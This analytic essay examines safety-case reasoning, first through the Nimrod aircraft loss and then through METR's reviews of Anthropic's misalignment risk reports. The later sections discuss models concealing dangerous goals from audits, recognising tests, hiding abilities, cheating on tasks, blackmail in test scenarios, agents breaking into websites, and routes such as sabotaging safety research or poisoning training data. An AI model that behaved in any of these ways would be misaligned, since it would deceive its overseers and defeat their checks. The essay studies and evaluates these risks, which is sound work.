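The Nimrod's record was real evidence of safety, but it supported much less than the safety case assumed. Suppose the fleet had flown 300,000 hours without a fire of this kind. If the true rate was one such fire per 300,000 hours, the fleet still had a 37% chance of getting that far without one. A design that could never catch fire in this way would have had a 100% chance, so the likelihood ratio is only about 2.7. Even that is too high, because it assumes the risk was constant. In-flight refuelling became permanent only in about 1989, and the heavy use of Nimrods over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq came later still, so most of the years without a fire came before the risk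 was highest.

### Faults that readers could have found

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists specific errors in the document. The table shows what someone would have needed in order to find each one, and adds two faults in the authors' conduct and attitude.

| Fault | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|
| Many hazards were still open or unclassified. | The reports themselves |
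| The authors relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the affected zone, which had neither. | A look at the aircraft or its drawings |
| They wrote that the duct was in use only during engine start, when it was in use throughout flight. | A question to the crew |
| They relied on the duct's insulation, which had gaps and was in poor condition in places. | An inspection |
| They put the chance of a coupling leak at one in a million flying hours. | Maintenance records |
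| BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose the scale of the unfinished work. | An inquiry into its conduct |
| The authors assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. | An inquiry into their attitude |

The estimate of one leak per million flying hours was far too low. By 2006, the operational Nimrod fleet had about one coupling leak a fortnight, or 26 a year. At the estimated rate, that many leaks would take 26 million flying hours a year, or nearly 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night. If the estimate was meant for each coupling separately, and a Nimrod had 100 of them, it would still take about 30 aircraft flying continuously.

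A reader could find any of the first five faults without knowing the authors' attitude. That attitude explains why nobody looked for them, and it helps explain how errors could survive a four-year project, since people who are sure of the answer have little reason to question a claim that agrees with it. The Military Aviation Authority notes that the claim about fire suppression could itself have discouraged further thought about the fire.

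The four false or misleading technical statements in the table all made the aircraft look safer, but this pattern does not show bias, because the manual lists errors that helped to hide a fatal hazard. Errors that made the Nimrod look more dangerous would not appear on such a list, however many there were. If careless mistakes were equally likely to go either way, four would all be reassuring only 1 time in 16, but that calculation assumes the errors were not selected for their direction. The evidence for the authors' assumption comes from the inquiry.

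Some of those responsible later accepted that the text had been wrong. According to Army Technology, the project team's leader, Baber, told the inquest that his team had graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable".

 He said it should have been graded higher, which would have led to further action.

### Leveson's criticism and the reply to it

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises three of her objections. First, people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and ignore evidence that it isn't (confirmation bias). Second, if they start only after the engineers have finished, their work can't influence the design, and they are under more pressure to conclude that the system is safe. Third,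 if they write the safety case mainly because a rule requires it, they will produce a document that nobody uses.

Her concern extends to regulators. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on an engineers' mailing list, Andrew Rae reported her suggestion that safety cases lead regulators to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. This would be more serious than bias in the authors, because regulators are supposed to correct for that bias.

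The Nimrod case partly fits her account. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the task was to demonstrate from old documents that the aircraft was safe, not to look for gaps. But Haddon-Cave's inquiry also found poor planning, rushed work and unread reports. An author with no opinion about the Nimrod could have left 40% of the hazards open for lack of time, and a biased argument can't mislead an adviser who doesn't read it. The inquiry doesn't show how much of the failure came from bias and how much from neglect.

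Haddon-Cave faulted this particular safety case for missing a danger that already existed, and he concluded that one drawn up with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. Critics sometimes overstate his findings. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, for example, describes his report as citing the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident.

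That is the basis of the usual reply to Leveson, that the fault lies in how people write safety cases, which they can learn to do better. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used, but warned that they could become a "comfort blanket". Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, reject the criticism that engineers produce safety cases only at the end of development, but accept confirmation bias as a credible risk.

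Peter Ladkin answered Rae by asking why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the American regulator don't suffer badly from it. A post in the related thread *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* added that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that its author saw no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. This is one engineer's experience, and it can't rule out a bias that affects both systems equally.

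Another post in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) put Leveson's claim in a more testable form: regulators are more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe when they judge safety cases than when they check that developers have taken specific precautions. Testing this would mean counting the unsafe systems each kind of regulator approved. Counting bad arguments would not be enough because, as the post points out, some systems are acceptably safe even though the arguments for them have many flaws.

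### How little anyone has measured

No study has made that count, and existing research addresses narrower questions. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, such as circular reasoning and the omission of key evidence. They based it partly on general lists of fallacies and partly on a survey of a few real, published safety arguments. Reviewers can use the taxonomy as a checklist, but such a small survey can't establish how common these mistakes are across an industry. Finding a fallacy also doesn't reveal its cause, since a biased author and a careless one can write the same circular argument.

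*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation authors use influences the structure of their argument. Hobbs was responding to research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Notation might matter because a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation begins with the goal of showing that the system is safe. Haddon-Cave warned that this can become a self-fulfilling prophecy unless authors make sure that "logic drives the answer". If another notation led authors to write less one-sided arguments, switching to it would be an easy improvement. However, an experiment on structure can't show whether reviewers would then approve fewer dangerous systems.

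Habli and colleagues looked for evidence on whether the effort that goes into safety cases would do more good elsewhere, and judged that evidence "poor". The main investigation they found, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own work. Reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Many practitioners like safety cases, but that could be because the cases work or because writing one makes engineers feel that it works.

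The researchers have good reasons for not having better evidence. Few safety cases are public, companies can't easily share their data, and no manager will pay to assure the same system twice so that someone can compare the results. Habli and colleagues note that most other safety activities lack such evidence too. They propose setting out rival theories of how safety cases change engineers' behaviour, including unfavourable ones, and then choosing the few practical studies that could distinguish between them. One theory might be that writing the argument makes engineers understand their system better, and another that it uses up time they would have spent finding hazards. Observing engineers at work could provide evidence for either.

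Without such studies, nobody can say how much confirmation bias distorts a typical safety case, or whether any of the proposed remedies reduces it. The argument for each remedy rests on how it is supposed to work.

### Hawkins's method

Hawkins thinks the existing notations are adequate but authors need a better process. His method has six stages. In the first, authors build one level of the "risk argument", which covers only the direct causes of hazards and what the designers have done about them. In the second, they look for challenges to it. By the end of the fourth, they have considered both present challenges and ones that might arise later, and have dealt with them in the safety case. They complete these four stages for one level before starting the next. The fifth stage is independent review, and in the sixth, authors decide when changes to the system or its operation require changes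 to the argument.

Hawkins's example is a pump that delivers controlled doses of insulin. The top claim is that it is "adequately safe for routine use", and the authors first define the pump, routine use and adequate safety. They then argue hazard by hazard from a log that lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Hawkins requires them to consider challenges to this argument before collecting evidence for the three corresponding claims, whereas an author following an older method might collect the evidence immediately. Someone might ask whether the log is complete, since a pump could also give a patient an electric shock, or whether patients use the pump as the guidelines describe. Until the authors have dealt with such challenges, they treat the argument as a proposal, not as something they are trying to confirm.

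Hawkins also separates the risk argument from two others. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust particular evidence, such as the quality of the tools that produced it. An operational argument covers how people use the system. When a safety case mixes the three, readers can easily lose sight of the hazards. On the Nimrod, a separate operational argument would have given the crews a short list of claims to check, and they could have corrected the statement that the duct was in use only during engine start.

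The method mainly improves the choice of evidence, because authors have to search for facts that count against each claim. It also improves the argument where a challenge exposes a gap. It does less to change the authors' attitude, since people who are sure their system is safe can fill the second stage with weak challenges and answer them all. One worked example can't show whether teams that use the method find more hazards than teams that don't.

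### Counter-cases

A counter-case is an argument for the opposite conclusion, that the system is not acceptably safe. Its authors start by denying the top claim and then look for premises that would support the denial. A counter-case for the Nimrod could have been very short:

1. Fuel escapes during in-flight refuelling, and couplings leak.
2. Escaped fuel can run along the fuselage and into the dry bay.
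3. The bay contains a duct hot enough to ignite fuel, with gaps in its insulation.
4. The aircraft has no means of putting out a fire there.
5. So a Nimrod can catch fire in flight in a place where nobody can fight the fire.

The Air Force's experience had already shown the first two premises to be true, and an inspection would have confirmed the other two. Although the argument doesn't show that a fire was likely on any particular flight, it does show that H73 had to be addressed before anyone called the aircraft safe. Pointing out that the aircraft had flown for 30 years did not adequately address it.

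A counter-case corrects a biased selection of evidence, because the team writing it has a reason to find what the first team overlooked or left out. Its effect on the original argument depends on whether the first team has to answer it. The first team may stay biased, and the second may be just as biased in the other direction. But a reader can compare the two cases, as in a court, if both teams had access to the same records.

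Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI regulators should read "risk cases" alongside safety cases. By "risk case" they meant a counter-case, a report arguing that a system's risks are unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected them. However, Haddon-Cave used the term differently. He wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" to make clear that they were about managing risk, not assuming safety.

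The government rejected four of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). That decision is not evidence for or against the value of hearing the opposite argument. It also left untested whether a new name would have changed how authors thought. The same question applies to the proposal for AI risk reports.

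### Independent assessors

QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, was willing to sign off reports it had not read, so it would presumably have signed off a good safety case as readily as this flawed one. Its approval therefore had a likelihood ratio of about one and gave the Ministry no evidence that BAE Systems had done the work properly.

Assessors can also read the whole safety case and still check the wrong things. A former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave found the same weakness in audits of military safety cases. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, warned that a safety case regime needs people skilled at criticising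 arguments as well as people skilled at writing them, and that the critics are often missing.

In its guide for inspectors, Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, tells them to look for a balanced account of the risk. A safety case should identify uncertainties as well as strengths and explain potential weaknesses openly, for instance in the summary. If a long safety case for a new kind of system lists no weaknesses, the inspector has reason to ask for more before deciding whether the argument works. ONR also encourages inspectors to read *The Nimrod Review*.

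Independent writers can know less about a system than insiders do. A railway inspector told Lord Cullen that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Haddon-Cave recommended that the regulator and the armed services write and maintain the cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. Those people know which statements are false and have a strong personal interest in safety, but they may also be used to the dangers. Nimrod crews and engineers had lived with fuel leaks since the 1970s without alarm, which Haddon-Cave described as the "normalization of deviance". It is probably best for insiders to help write the case and for someone else to decide whether to accept it.

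An assessor can find faults in a safety case's argument and evidence, but the authors have to repair them. Assessment doesn't directly change the authors' attitude, though they may take more care if they expect a competent critic who can refuse approval.

### Arguments for finished systems

The Nimrod's design was more than 30 years old before anyone wrote a safety case for it. Feakins and colleagues argued in March 2026 that AI developers similarly leave the safety case until after they have built a new system. In the research they reviewed, a developer trains a model, tests it, and then argues that it is safe to release because the tests revealed no unacceptable behaviour. In aviation and other established fields, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system goes out of service.

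They compare this with the way engineers justify confidence in an aircraft. An aircraft is safe to fly because its designers made decisions to reduce particular dangers, not because test aircraft didn't crash. Engineers do test how engine parts withstand bird strikes, but those tests are one step in a longer argument. An equivalent AI safety case might explain how the developer changed a model's training to limit its knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. It might also record that, before building a new architecture, managers considered whether it would make the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

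The criticism from Feakins and colleagues also weakens one of the main reasons for using safety cases in AI. Researchers often recommend them because nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries have relied on them. If AI developers borrow the name but leave out those industries' methods, the industries' record gives little support to the new practice. Feakins and colleagues don't accuse the researchers of wanting to produce confirmatory paperwork, and they find much of the testing rigorous, but they fear that the approach could still lead to "paper safety".

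Some of this criticism may apply less now than it did in March. OpenAI's September proposal would require developers to produce safety documentation before continuing a training run, while they could still change the training. But this documentation can still have no effect if nobody is willing to act on it.

Writing the premises after the decision doesn't weaken the inference from them, but it limits which premises developers can truthfully offer. They can report how the finished model behaves, but they can't claim to have designed out a danger that nobody considered during design. If the model is capable enough to recognise a test and hide an ability, its behaviour alone may be weak evidence of safety, and the missing premises about design may be the ones the safety case most needs.

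A safety case written late also leaves its authors with worse choices when they find a problem. Kelly called the result an "apologetic safety case". Redesigning the finished system may be too expensive, and restricting its use may be unwelcome, so the authors assemble whatever evidence they have into an argument that "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". Even if every premise in such an argument is true, a reader has particular reason to check for evidence the authors left out.

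Late safety cases can still be useful. The Nimrod's was decades late, but it was the best opportunity to find the fault before it killed anyone. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised anyone writing a safety case for an old system to identify the hazards, judge whether the controls are adequate, and indicate where the system needs further work, rather than try to reconstruct the case that someone should have written during development. They recommended that the top claim then be that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe".

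## How outside reviewers judged Anthropic's arguments

METR read Anthropic's risk reports closely and questioned the company about them, whereas QinetiQ had signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports behind it. METR published its objections claim by claim in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. Each time it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but its opinion of the argument got worse, and by May 2026 it thought Anthropic had failed to support that conclusion.

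### The argument about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report covered "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It left out harm that people deliberately cause with a model's help. Anthropic made three general claims about Claude Opus 4.

| Claim | Main evidence | Weakness that Anthropic admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work. | It made clear errors on long tasks, called software functions that don't exist and sometimes got two- or three-digit sums wrong. Earlier models had similar problems. | The errors set only a rough, intuitive limit on what it can do. |
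| On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to. | It did poorly on three tests of this ability. | Better prompting might have raised its scores noticeably. |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. | An audit with well over a dozen methods and hundreds of hours of human testing found none. | In rare and extreme test scenarios, it took clearly misaligned actions such as blackmail. |

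These claims depend on one another. A model with dangerous goals might behave well in an audit because it recognised the test, so Anthropic asked whether deception could have distorted the evidence for each claim. To hide dangerous goals, Opus 4 would have had to avoid every slip across hundreds of simulated situations, which Anthropic argued was unlikely because the model was so bad at covering its tracks. Anthropic defended that second claim by pointing to the model's general unreliability. The evidence that Opus 4 had no dangerous goals was therefore good only if the model was not very capable.

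An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a harmless model passes the audit 90% of the time, and a model with dangerous goals that it can't conceal passes 10% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 9. A dangerous model that could conceal its goals would pass as often as a harmless one, so for that model a pass is no evidence at all. If a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a dangerous model could conceal its goals, the ratio is

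0.90 / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 6.4.

At a 50% chance, it falls to 1.8. The same audit result is therefore much weaker evidence for a more capable model. Anthropic wrote that models might soon be able to subvert many of its assessments, and that it had already seen warning signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic did not think its three claims were enough by themselves, because they gave strong reassurance about plans that would take long, reliable and covert work, but less about a single harmful act. It also examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and sabotaging decisions inside a major government. It was least able to rule out a model leaking secrets to damage Anthropic, the route furthest from direct catastrophe.

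In the introduction, Anthropic named four "pillars" of its conclusion: the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the company's monitoring and security. Anthropic wrote that substantially weakening any one of them could substantially increase the risk, so by its own account the conclusion depended on all four. It didn't say how large the increase would be, and its authors could not agree on a probability for the conclusion. The model's limited abilities probably mattered most, since much of the evidence about its goals depended on them.

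### Two reviews of the pilot report

In October 2025, METR accepted both Anthropic's argument and its conclusion, with reservations. It agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks and that each of the nine routes added little risk, and it "mostly" agreed with the claims about concealment and goals. It judged that the evidence for the claims the conclusion depended on was, taken together, rigorous enough to support it.

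METR's main reservation was that Anthropic had evidence that Opus 4 could not hide what it was doing on complex tasks, but used this to rule out concealment that might be simple. A model might not need to write out any reasoning to recognise a test or leave a bad motive unmentioned. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning and thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of it without this being obvious from the evaluations. In the audit example, this is a reason to raise the 5%.

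The disagreement lowered METR's confidence only slightly. METR still considered such reasoning unlikely, because of experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Anthropic's own argument relied on both points, so METR was weighing the company's premises differently, not replacing them.

Several smaller criticisms were about evidence that supported less than Anthropic thought. Anthropic's auditors had found flaws that colleagues had deliberately trained into models. METR was not surprised, because those flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger, and it doubted that the exercise was much evidence that auditors could find subtle or rare ones. Anthropic had also cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 as a sign of the model's limits, but METR thought this was barely evidence that the model was unreliable on complex tasks.

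METR also asked Anthropic to specify which pieces of evidence were critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if they were wrong. This amounts to asking for the removal test. Anthropic had applied a similar test to its four pillars, but not to the individual findings supporting them.

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote the internal review. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by the report's lead author, describes how the team checked the facts, analysed many of the results itself and wrote a critique. The team disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues likewise wrote that both sets of reviewers endorsed their assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

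The two favourable reviews are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be, because METR had read a draft of the internal review and both teams relied heavily on Anthropic's data.

In their reply, Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and thought that more discussion could have settled some disagreements. They said the exercise led to substantial changes in their account of the dangers and to training changes meant to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Anthropic later began to test whether its audits would catch a model trying to sabotage the company. It trained three versions of an internal model to do things like delete data. These "overt saboteurs", as Anthropic called them, are easier to catch than the subtle misalignment that worried METR, but an audit that missed them would be seriously flawed.

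*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* says that METR agreed with "the conclusion that we've shown risk is very low". This involves two judgements, that the risk is very low and that Anthropic has shown it. METR more or less accepted both in 2025, but not in 2026.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the evidence from its release

Anthropic prepared the 2025 report for practice and the next one, on Claude Opus 4.6, to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Opus 4.6 report covered eight routes to catastrophe, leaving out the leaks that Anthropic had found hardest to rule out, and made four general claims. METR assessed each claim in March 2026.

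| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| A model trained by its current methods is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals. | Mostly agree |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment. | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult, given the company's safeguards. | Agree |

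METR agreed that the assessment had found nothing, but was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden something from it.

METR had two reasons for this doubt. It expected Opus 4.6 to recognise that the test scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. The examples of misaligned behaviour in its review include cheating on METR's own tasks, which it found in 19 runs of Opus 4.6 and five of Opus 4.5, though it had not tested the two models with the same software or searched for cheating in the same way.

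This weakness affected other parts of the argument. Anthropic relied on the alignment assessment to argue that three of the eight routes added little risk: diffuse underperformance on safety research, poisoning of training data, and sabotage of government decisions. METR only "mostly" agreed with that conclusion for these three routes.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic gave very little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The company relied mainly on a small staff survey and made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks.

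METR also found that Anthropic's 2026 report left out a premise. Anthropic argued that the model was unlikely to sabotage research at other AI developers. That argument would be much weaker if another major developer used Claude on a large scale with less thorough safeguards. The 2025 report had listed the absence of such a developer as a load-bearing claim, so anyone who compared the two public reports could have noticed the omission.

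After Anthropic revised its report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had mainly considered reinforcement learning as a source of dangerous goals, although earlier training stages might also produce them. Revising the text can fix this kind of omission, but resolving the doubts about the alignment assessment would have required new experiments.

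METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experimentation. It added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability.

An uneventful release is fairly good evidence about a model's abilities but poor evidence about its goals. If Opus 4.6 were far more capable than the tests suggested, its customers would probably have noticed within those first weeks. Suppose the chance of that is 80%. The absence of any such discovery then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.20 = 5 in favour of limited ability. If the model had concealed dangerous goals, a few weeks of ordinary use might have exposed them only 20% of the time, so the ratio in favour of it having no such goals would be 1 / 0.80 = 1.25.

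Evidence from a model's public use also can't justify the decision to release that model, because the evidence doesn't exist yet when the developer decides. In 2025, Anthropic excluded most evidence from after the release of Opus 4 because it wanted an argument that it could apply to later models.

### The survey of sixteen employees

METR's May review covered one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the February report that dealt with several kinds of danger. The section was about research and development that AI systems carry out themselves, which could speed up dangerous technology faster than people could respond. Anthropic's argument, as METR reconstructs it, has roughly four steps:

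1. Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. So it is not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research serves as an early indicator for other fields, so Opus 4.6 is not close to automating those either.
4. So the risk that it causes a catastrophe by automating research in any field is very low.

Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees for the first step. In that survey, Anthropic followed up with five people whose answers had implied higher capability.

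The survey's most serious fault was its answer options. The key question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have picked the same answer. Even sixteen honest and accurate answers of this kind can't show whether the chance is very low or substantial. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

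METR thought the survey's wording might also have encouraged low answers. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is a level of stricter safeguards in Anthropic's policy), and employees were told in the introduction that their answers were a main input to deciding whether the model had reached that level. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor problem and did not think mentioning the survey's purpose was inappropriate.

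METR was more concerned that employees might be poor judges of the question, however neutral the wording. It had run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, which made it sceptical of people's estimates of what AI does for their work. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model estimated the most it could do.

The sample was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers believed Opus 4.6 could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them 19% of the time. Anthropic could easily have asked more people, and METR recommended that it do so.

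Even with a better survey, the rest of the argument would have had a gap, which readers can find without access to the company. METR described a situation in which AI systems do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people choose the overall direction. Step 2 could be true in that situation, because it is not full automation, but AI progress could still accelerate enormously, with the same dangers that Anthropic was trying to rule out.

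METR thought step 3 was probably correct but wanted an argument for it. Anthropic could, for example, have compared models with human experts in several fields, or reported what happened when specialists tried to automate their own work. METR did not investigate this in depth because it lacked expertise in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity.

### A true conclusion with an inadequate argument

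METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. It wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had substantially automated any of those fields.

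Anthropic had also given METR private evidence, including an analysis of how Anthropic's staff used the model, results on a general capabilities index, and examples of the model's mistakes. This evidence meaningfully lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but METR still needed the outside evidence to call the risk very low.

Its grades for the main claims show where the argument failed.

| Claim | Anthropic's reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
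|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields. | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now. | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low. | Significant issues | Agree |

METR believed the premise and the conclusion, but was not sure that the premise was enough to support the conclusion.

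The grades make the reasoning look better than METR thought it was. METR reserved the grade "critical" for faults that made it significantly disagree with the report's conclusion. Once outside evidence had persuaded METR that the conclusion was true, no fault in Anthropic's reasoning could earn that grade, however serious. METR acknowledged that without that evidence it would have asked for much more information and, if the answers had not been good enough, called some of the faults critical. The grade was "significant issues" in both March and May, so a reader who compared only the grades might conclude that the two arguments were equally good. METR's written verdict, that the evidence was "inadequate to establish" the conclusion, better reflects its view of the reasoning.

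Suppose that, before reading anything about Opus 4.6, a reader was 80% confident that it could not automate research. Suppose also that the survey has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the later outside evidence has a ratio of 20. These numbers are invented, but METR's comments do suggest that the survey was the weaker evidence.

| Evidence counted | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
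| Survey only | 6 to 1 | 0.86 |
| Outside evidence only | 80 to 1 | 0.988 |
| Both | 120 to 1 | 0.992 |

In February, the survey was most of what Anthropic had offered the public, and it left a 14% chance that the model could automate research. By May, the survey barely added to the reader's confidence.

METR's agreement therefore gives readers a good reason to believe that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of this kind. Part of the evidence is public, since anyone can see that nobody has credibly reported an automated laboratory. But METR's agreement gives readers no reason to accept the same argument for another model. METR pointed out that neither Anthropic's report nor its own review applied to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had released that model with a similar survey, readers' position would again have matched the second row of the table at best.

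It also doesn't show that Anthropic had justified its confidence in February. METR would probably have said that the grounds Anthropic gave at the time, which are the ones that count under the *Chenery* rule, did not justify it. Anthropic's conclusion was very likely true, but readers learned this mostly from other people and from the passage of time.

After Anthropic responded to the review, METR expected the company to correct its count of the answers and to describe the improvements that the survey asked about as "modest". METR's updated review therefore dropped one significant and one minor objection, but kept its verdict on the argument. The corrections would make Anthropic's description of the survey accurate, but they would not make the survey better evidence.

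### Reactions to the August report

The Next Web reported that Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) states that the company raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests could no longer measure how capable its models were. The same problem had led it to rely on a survey in February.

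thezvi published a critique of the report that went through its claims about misalignment one by one. He noted that the claims added up to a "very low" risk and that Anthropic had rated it "low" anyway because of increased uncertainty. The company was allowing for the possibility that its own argument was wrong. It also stated that if its first claim failed, and the models did have strong covert abilities, many of the other claims would fail too. METR had asked for this kind of statement in 2025.

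Like METR, thezvi sometimes accepted a claim without accepting the argument for it. Anthropic claimed that severe misalignment would do little harm if it was unknown and appeared only in particular situations. He found the arguments "pretty weak" because they rested mostly on the company's experience, but he thought the claim was probably true. He rejected outright Anthropic's claim that something would be somewhat likely to limit the harm if severe misalignment was unknown but widespread. He replied that people were unlikely to have done anything about misalignment they had not detected.

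The two reviewers disagreed about whether ruling out eight routes to catastrophe is enough. METR accepted this step in March without listing any faults in it, but thezvi did not accept it in August, when Anthropic used much the same list. He argued that a company can prepare for the dangers it has written down, so its success against them is little evidence about how it would handle dangers it has not thought of. He pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, in which much of the harm was a by-product of the agents' goals, whereas Anthropic's account of misalignment covered only intentional harm. METR made its judgement four months before the break-in, which may explain some of the disagreement.

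He also checked one premise against Anthropic's own history. The company relied partly on its monitoring of records of what its models do, which it expected would let it notice if they were behaving very badly. But in one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by the events at OpenAI. This failure is a good reason to lower the probability of the premise, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic would miss sabotage inside the company, where its monitoring may be better.

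For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR made its own assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the four companies it studied would set up rogue deployments, rather than starting from a developer's argument. This approach avoids what happened in May, when the reviewer had to supply most of the evidence for someone else's conclusion. However, it doesn't judge whether the developer had good reasons for its decisions.

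### Criticism without accusation

METR graded the claims on whether Anthropic had given adequate information, whether its reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. None of these criteria required an opinion about why Anthropic had made a claim. A supporter or an opponent of the company could also have made the most damaging criticisms, which were that the lowest answer in the survey covered everything from 0% to 50% and that full automation is not the only way AI could greatly accelerate research.

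METR's comments on the survey's wording come closest to a criticism of motive. A company that wanted reassuring answers might have written those questions, or a busy employee might have written them without much thought. METR criticised the effect the wording could have on respondents and proposed more neutral wording, which is the same remedy in either case.

Someone looking for bias could count how many of the corrected errors favoured Anthropic. Three made its case look stronger, because Anthropic treated a missing answer as a negative one, left out the word "modest", and at first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on its models' written reasoning. A fourth, its report that Opus 4.6 completed hidden side tasks 18% of the time, probably made the model look more dangerous than it was. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt Anthropic's case, at least three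 out of four would help it 31% of the time. The four errors are also not a fair sample, because METR was looking mainly for places where Anthropic had claimed too much.

Motives still mattered for the answers METR could not check. It had to assume good faith on many points in the 2025 review, and its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the process. Anthropic corrected its first answer about training pressure and blamed internal miscommunications. A company that wanted to hide the pressure could have repeated that answer, and METR might never have found out.
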